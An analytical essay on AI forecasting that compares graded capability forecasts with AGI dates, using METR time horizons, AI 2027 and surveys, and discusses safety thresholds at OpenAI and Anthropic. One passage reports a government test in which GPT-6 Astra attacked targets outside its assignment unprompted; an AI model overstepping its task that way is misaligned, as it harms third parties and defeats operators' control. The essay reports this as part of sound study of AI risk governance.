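**Linking versions** makes it possible to settle an older question after the test suite changes. Five models with horizons of nearly an hour or more have results on both of METR's suites. Their measured horizons rose by 7% to 55% with the new suite in January 2026, and the median rise was 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on the original suite and no result on the new one at the time. Adding 18% gives an estimate of 144 minutes, but applying the full range of increases gives 131 to 189. The same conversion would be badly wrong for the two old versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell. Linking therefore works best when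 the models tested on both suites are about as capable as the model whose result is being converted.

Ranges help with uncertain measurements. In a January 2026 post for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the results. Requiring the whole confidence interval to be above a threshold would rarely settle anything, since Opus 4.6's interval starts at 5.3 hours although its central estimate is 12. Asking for a forecast of the horizon itself usually works better. Whether Opus 4.5's horizon was 4.9 or 5.3 hours would hardly affect a score based on how close the forecast was, but it would decide whether a forecast about a five-hour threshold was right.

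Forecasts about levels need named judges, and other forecasts benefit from them, because no author can foresee every way a test might change. The judges should be independent of the companies whose models they assess, and forecasters should know who they are before answering. For a measure like METR's horizon, the judges would decide only the cases that the rules don't cover. For "Competent AGI", they would also need to choose the tasks and the pass mark, and should publish both before anyone makes a forecast.

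## The forecasting record so far

Nobody can yet directly compare the accuracy of graded forecasts and AGI dates, because graded forecasts usually resolve within months, while most predicted AGI dates are still in the future. The only AGI dates that have already failed are early ones, so the record makes optimists look worse than sceptics. People can still check how graded forecasts turned out and how far the predicted AGI dates have moved in the meantime.

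### Ngo and Kokotajlo, three years later

In the 2023 comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Kokotajlo listed yearly values of t, the human task length in Ngo's t-AGI scale. He gave his own forecast and his guess at Ngo's, which he based on the tenfold increase every year and a half that Ngo had just suggested.

| Year | Ngo's t, as Kokotajlo guessed it (seconds) | Kokotajlo's t (seconds) |
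|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | infinite |
| 2028 | 2,500 | – |
| 2029 | 10,000 | – |
| 2032 | 1,000,000 | – |

METR's time horizons are far above the forecasts in both columns. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes (210 seconds) in March 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours (43,200 seconds) in February 2026, compared with forecasts of 100 and 2,000 seconds.

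That doesn't show both men were too pessimistic, because a t-AGI is a much stricter standard than METR's 50% horizon on software tasks. Naam's figure of 16 minutes (960 seconds) for OpenAI's own research tasks at 80% success falls between the two forecasts for 2026, and a wider range of work could give a figure below both forecasts.

Comparing growth rates avoids some of this problem, because a measure can start too high and still grow at the right speed. The last column uses METR's time horizons for GPT-4, GPT-4o (5 minutes, May 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and Opus 4.6, so its periods are only roughly a year long.

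| Period | Ngo | Kokotajlo | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 5-fold | 7-fold | 12-fold |
| 2025 to 2026 | 4-fold | 20-fold | 12-fold |
| All three years | 100-fold | 400-fold | about 200-fold |

The total is between the two forecasts. The slow start and faster finish look more like Kokotajlo's column, and a later commenter thought his prediction was "holding up pretty well". But the jump from 5 minutes to 60 crossed the part of METR's scale where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises, so the scale may account for some of the acceleration.

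Ngo's post also said that AI was a couple of years away from 1-hour AGI, a much faster forecast than the one in the table. At a tenfold increase every year and a half, going from one second to one hour would take more than five years. METR's software horizon passed an hour in early 2025, about when the faster forecast implied, though that alone doesn't make a model a 1-hour AGI.

### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

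Ngo also listed things he thought AI would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025, and things he thought the best people would still do better. Several of these predictions can now be graded, at least roughly.

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | coding agents in wide use; a software horizon of over five hours | probably right |
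| AI beats any human at any computer task an office worker can do in ten minutes | 72.6% on OSWorld's simple computer tasks | wrong |
| 5% of US adults report multiple romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot | about 6% used AI for companionship daily | unclear |
| The best people are still better at pursuing a plan over several days | no measured horizon near that length | probably right |
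| AI writes better business plans than any individual could, averaged over all of McKinsey's clients | no such comparison | can't be graded |

The companionship figure comes from Murphy and colleagues, whose experts forecast a rise to 15% of adults, about two and a half times the 2025 level. Someone can talk to an AI companion every day without having a romantic relationship with it, so the forecast doesn't settle the question.

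Even if every prediction were graded, they couldn't be scored properly, because Ngo gave only "more than 50%" as the probability of each. A wrong prediction has a Brier score of 0.26 if made at 51% and 0.90 if made at 95%. Ngo expected most of the predictions to come true within about two years, but allowed two and three quarters because other people might grade more strictly.

Kokotajlo replied that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do everything on Ngo's list of remaining human advantages, except possibly manual labour. That list includes writing novels and making scientific breakthroughs, so the two men's forecasts will soon differ much more clearly in ways that can be checked.

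### How METR's 2025 trend did

In March 2025 METR reported that the best time horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. At 207 days per doubling, that is 1.67 doublings, which gives a forecast of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6.

The table repeats the calculation for other leading models. METR published the measurements in January 2026, except those for Opus 4.6.

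| Model | Released | Forecast from the trend | Measured | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 |

The trend's forecasts were too low every time. For the last three models, the forecast was below the entire confidence interval. On that trend, AI would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, 13 months later than it did.

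The seven-month trend still did better than assuming no change. It missed by 1.9 doublings, while a forecast that horizons would stay at 60 minutes missed by 3.6. Extending the faster growth since 2024 would have come closer. With the 109-day doubling time that METR later calculated on its original suite, the forecast would have been nine hours. But that calculation included models from late 2025, so a forecaster in February 2025 couldn't have used it.

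### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario ends in a dated event but makes many smaller predictions along the way. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 1 means AI is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is progressing half as fast as the scenario predicted.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
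| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. It averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate the result. The average over the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%.

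The result for METR's 80% horizon depends on which prediction is graded. AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the group's published graph. That curve contained an error, but it was the one readers saw in 2025, so a strict grader would use 0.66.

The group converted the pace into a date by stretching the remaining schedule. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and described AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or about December 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

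In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, so part of the rise may come from the change in which predictions they counted. The least accurate prediction was for public concern about AI, which had barely grown in the survey they used. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had placed in mid-2026.

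Three months later, AI's speedup of AI progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, according to a calculation by Lifland and colleagues from METR's findings at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought it hard to say exactly how much. However, the growth that Naam found on OpenAI's own research tasks was much slower than AI 2027 implied.

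The end of 2026 will provide a harder check. In a central run at AI 2027's speed, the 80% horizon is then about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching 120 hours would take more than five doublings between April and December, or about one every seven weeks. METR's January suite has no tasks long enough to confirm such a horizon.

The group also graded its own predictions, some of which were vague. One reader pointed out that AI 2027 never defined how often a company would have to retrain a model for it to count as "frequently updated".

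### What the panels got right

The best results for graded forecasts come from a survey that Epoch AI analysed. Its 421 respondents, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
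| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were generally good, but the revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. Forecasters could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the benchmarks, 70% to 87% of those ranges contained it, compared with only 58% on revenue. Some forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%.

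Respondents also said when they expected machines to beat people at every task. On the benchmark questions, where higher scores mean better forecasts, those who expected this by 2030 averaged −0.01 and those with later dates averaged 0.06. The difference could easily be due to chance. People with later dates tended to forecast slower benchmark progress, but some sceptics expect AI to score highly on benchmarks and don't think those scores mean much. Forecasting next year's benchmark results accurately is therefore weak evidence that someone's AGI date is right.

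An older tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute gathered predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022, had worse results. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they had given to the AI outcomes that later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
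| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9% | 21% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2% | 9% |

The first three rows are graded forecasts and the last is a dated event. It is rare for the same people to have made both kinds of forecast. Both groups did worst on the dated event, but there was only one, and it may have been harder to predict in any format.

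Across the 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast did much better than individuals, but there was no good evidence that it beat the formula.

The superforecasters in this tournament also predicted later dates for AGI than the experts did. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, their median for advanced AI was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. AI progress surprised the experts less, but that may not make their date more reliable, because the institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and people's estimates of long-term risks.

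The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel may have underestimated AI again. Its experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, close to the medians of the superforecasters (3.5 hours) and the public (3 hours). But according to the institute, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

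The experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run trend. If the record had doubled every 131 days, the rate METR had measured since 2023, it would have grown from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 5.8 hours by the end of December. The question is still open, but the longest horizon on record can fall only if METR revises it, so these medians will probably prove too low.

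Metaculus users had made a similar mistake. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their average score was 0.70, compared with the site's average of 2.17 for questions with numerical answers and zero for spreading probability evenly over the possible range. Accuracy was about the same for questions that resolved within a year and those that took around two, though this is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050.

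### How forecasts for separate tasks came out

AI Impacts has the longest record, because in 2016 it asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Levermore (2023) judged in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* that AI had done ten of them by early 2023, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts.

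The Brier score was 0.19, although Levermore gives 0.21 in another version of the analysis. Making every forecast period 1.5 times longer or shorter would have raised it to at least 0.26, so the researchers had the overall speed about right. Swapping the forecasts between tasks at random raised it to 0.31, so they also had some idea of which tasks would come first. But someone who knew only that AI would do ten of the 32 tasks, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known in 2016 that the total would be ten, but the comparison shows how little the researchers gained from telling one task from another.

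AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022, and this time the answers look much worse. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counts nine tasks that AI did earlier than the median forecast and none that it did later. AI had already done some of these before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers predicted this would take until 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and could do five tasks that they had expected to be four to ten years away.

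The count of nine to none is limited evidence against the forecasts, because no task could have been late yet. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest of the 2022 forecasts was for 2024. A fairer check uses the dates by which researchers gave AI a 10% chance of doing each task. If those dates had been well calibrated, AI would have done about three of the 32 tasks before them, but it did eight.

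Alexander suspects that researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. The second survey came six years after the first, and its typical forecast was for a date three years later. If he is right, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky that AI progress sped up when it did.

### Why a moving median isn't an error

The Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI has moved much further than any of these task forecasts. It began at 2055, dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, then rose again by about 15 years. In spring 2022 it fell to around 2030, after Google and DeepMind published papers on two new models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it. By late October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027.

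Alexander points out that if the latest estimate in 2023 was right, the one from three years earlier was 25 years off. This compares two forecasts, neither of which has been checked against an outcome. Lifland made a similar comparison in August 2026. He had earlier expected a superhuman coder in 2030, while his group's model gave December 2028, and he now thought his own date looked better. By November he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027.

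A forecast should change when there is news, and sometimes even when there is none. If someone thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, their median arrival date is always about 13 and a half years away. Each year that passes without AGI moves that date one year later, even though the forecaster hasn't made a mistake or changed their mind.

A change in the median forecast would count against forecasters if they could have predicted it. If they know that their median usually drops after a major release, and they expect more major releases, they should already have lowered it. The swing after GPT-3 also looks bad, because Alexander could find almost no reason for the years that forecasters added back. The later fall is harder to judge, because it could reflect either a run of surprising progress or forecasters who kept reacting too late.

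### What a fair test would need

A fair test would ask the same forecasters about the same outcome in both formats. Suppose the outcome is whether any public model has an 80% horizon of at least eight hours at the end of 2028. In the dated format, each forecaster gives a probability distribution over the year a public model first reaches eight hours. In the graded format, each gives a distribution over the longest horizon of any public model at the end of 2028. Both answers imply a probability for the same event, so a proper scoring rule can compare them.

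| Format | Implied probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Graded | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The probabilities here are invented. A perfectly consistent forecaster would give the same probability in both formats, but people's answers often change with the wording. Researchers would have to randomise the order of the questions and leave a gap between them so that people don't just copy their first answer. They would also need many outcomes, because a single outcome would favour whichever format happened to produce the closer probability.

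No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of graded forecasts with that of date forecasts. AI Impacts came close in 2016, when it asked some researchers when AI would have even odds of being able to do a particular task, and others how likely AI was to be able to do it within a given period. For writing a Top 40 song, the first group put even odds ten years away, but the second group gave only a 27.5% chance for the same period. Those ten years ended in 2026, so someone could now score both sets of answers. That would compare two ways of asking about dates, but it wouldn't test a graded scale.

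The 2022 tournament will provide another comparison in 2030. Participants, whose benchmark forecasts are already on record, also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. If he doesn't, both groups will have Brier scores below 0.01, so the result will barely distinguish them. If he does, the scores will be about 0.98 for superforecasters and 0.83 for experts.

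## What graded forecasts are useful for

An inaccurate forecast can still help someone decide what to do. METR's 2025 trend underestimated every later model's time horizon, but a security team that relied on it would have prepared sooner than one that expected no change. For some decisions, though, a date is more useful than a scale.

### Which decisions need a date

An arrival date is most useful for planning long projects that have to finish before AGI arrives. On the Astral Codex Ten forecast, a research project that ends in late 2027 has a 75% chance of finishing in time, and one that ends in late 2034 has a 50% chance. The longer project would have to be at least one and a half times as valuable to be the better choice. To get those odds from a chart of time horizons, someone has to pick a horizon and forecast when AI will reach it.

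A college deciding whether to expand a two-year bookkeeping course needs a forecast of the share of bookkeeping tasks AI will be able to do, and a separate forecast of how fast firms will adopt it. An AGI date would help little, because AI might take over most bookkeeping long before it could do most other work, or small firms might ignore it for years after it could do their bookkeeping.

People choosing research topics can use an ability profile. If models still lack long-term memory, researchers can work out in advance how to supervise a model that remembers months of work. Safety measures also depend on particular abilities. A model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else calls for protection against hacking, whether or not anyone considers it AGI.

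### Duties tied to one ability

Some AI companies have adopted if-then commitments, promising to take certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, when staff or thieves could already misuse it.

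Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage. In May 2025, Anthropic applied an earlier rule like CB-1 to Claude Opus 4. It gave the model stronger protections after evaluators found that it might help novices build bioweapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2.

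OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the first time it had given any model that rating (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It had warned on 7 August that it couldn't rule this out, and had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI still began releasing the model two days after the rating, but it limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A rule about AGI would have given OpenAI no reason to restrict hacking in particular.

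The UK AI Security Institute later tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A forecaster who used only a scale of hacking skill would have missed this change in how often models attack unprompted.

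### How early the warning has to come

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build, and AI becomes dangerous without it once the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double three times during construction. Work therefore has to start at 40 / 2³, or five hours. In general:

**warning level = danger level / 2^(time needed / doubling time)**

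The last column of the table allows two extra months for testing a model and publishing the result.

| Doubling time | Start building at | Start building at, with two months for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 4 months | 5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 6 months | 10 hours | 7.9 hours |

A company that waits until the horizon is 20 hours, half the danger level, has only four months left. But managers have to approve the spending at five hours, when the danger still looks remote and the case for spending seems weak.

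The doubling time can also change after work begins. If the company starts at five hours and the doubling time then lengthens to six months, the safeguard sits unused for half a year. If it shortens to three months, AI becomes dangerous three months before the safeguard is ready. When the harm could be severe, a late safeguard is much worse than an early one, so the company has a reason to plan for the fastest plausible trend.

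OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, less than seven months before it placed Astra at Critical. A company that reached High and only then started work on a safeguard that takes 12 months would have finished about five months too late. Levels this close together work as warnings only if the company starts preparing for the higher one before it reaches the lower one.

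### A threshold on the speed of research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI's effect on its own research, which it calls "dramatic acceleration". Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

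A threshold on research speed can catch a danger that a threshold on full automation would miss. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its case on automated research, partly because the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR's November study found this kind of acceleration while human researchers still ran the work and used AI mainly as an assistant.

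METR carried out that study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff, as Mowshowitz reports. Anthropic turned down a few requests. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

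METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1.4 to 2.4 across the interval).

Both ranges include a doubling, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts the whole speedup or only the part due to AI. Total progress, at 1.9 times the old rate, has nearly doubled, but AI's own contribution is further from doubling it. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI alone had doubled it.

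The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scores support only about 1.4. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump that he doesn't count as a lasting change of pace. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Both points can be right, and nobody outside METR and Anthropic can weigh them against each other. Rodriguez adds that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly always got a figure of around two. These checks don't fully answer Ord, because most ways of analysing the same scores would still include the jump.

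Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that removing most of the best evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report made it harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR was worried about. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public can't check the evidence for a threshold that is supposed to protect them.

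### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares what Anthropic told investors with what it published about its newest model. With METR's findings and the earlier risk report added, the sequence is:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | not reached; progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
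| 2 November | first amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's study | progress about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model hasn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | second amended share prospectus | met, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

When METR checked the August claim against Anthropic's private numbers, it calculated a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was true, but readers would hardly have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues' work, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

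The last two rows of the table are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains that the policy's extra measures apply when the company either observes or anticipates a doubling. Acting on an anticipated doubling is the only way to get any warning time, but here only eight days separated "may imminently meet" from "met". According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications of crossing the threshold but didn't say what it would do about it.

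The policy gives Anthropic a lot of freedom in how it responds. Anthropic once promised to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold and the company couldn't be certain it was safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with more flexible responses, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors went ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version a plan of action that the company can change at any time. He thinks the most important parts are the regular risk reports, the published safety roadmap and the power of senior executives and the board to block big advances.

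Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives a reason to keep such rules easy to change. He argues that thorough research on AI's risks could take decades, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and improve them as they learn. He would judge a company by how often it revises its rules and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. The direction of the revisions also matters by that test. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level before it built a model that needed the third. Obsolete found that when the company released such a model in 2025, it had specified the dangerous abilities for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs it had also promised.

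### What a scale costs

Readers often mistake a chart of one ability for a chart of general ability. Many took METR's first time-horizon chart as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts argues that the study has little to do with AGI, beyond some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. News reports can add to the confusion. The Decoder put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours in its headline but gave the 27-minute horizon for 80% success only in the text. It also said the test covered only 14 samples, when the suite had 170 tasks.

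Developers can also tune their models to the tests used to measure progress. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when METR compares its models with those of rivals. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic had previously done less of this tuning. If Anthropic later caught up, its models' scores would have accelerated more than their real abilities.

When crossing a threshold brings burdensome duties, a company instead benefits from scoring low, or from reporting 1.97 as "less than 2". Outside evaluators with access to internal data make both harder, and the public would not have learned of the 1.97 figure without METR.

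When there are several scales, people can easily pick the one that suits their argument. All the figures below are about how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | growth in benchmark scores, with Ord's correction |
| 1.9 times | growth in benchmark scores, by METR's estimate |
| more than 2 times | a researcher's total output, inferred from the amount of code |
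| 8 times | code merged per contributor per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
| 12 times | employees' own estimates of their productivity |

The third figure is from Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who assumed that new code was as good and as concise as old code. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Infobae reports that METR considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in an informal poll and one person's productivity isn't the company's rate of progress. People can still quote whichever figure suits their purpose, such as 12 to raise the alarm or 1.4 to calm investors. Companies can limit this selective quoting by naming the scale that triggers a duty before they know the results.

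### What a date costs

A company that has its safeguards ready on the median date for AGI has a 50% chance of being too late, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. To keep that chance to 25% or less under the Astral Codex Ten forecast, it would have to be ready by 2027, seven years before the median.

A date also gives people little to act on before AGI arrives. If a company expects AGI in 2034, its staff can't tell from the date alone whether to strengthen security in 2030. They could decide by using a graded measure, such as whether a model can hack well-defended systems.

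Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at the think tank RAND, responded to METR's study by saying that now is the time to prepare, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). People can follow that advice without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, if they know which ability they are preparing for and how long preparing will take.
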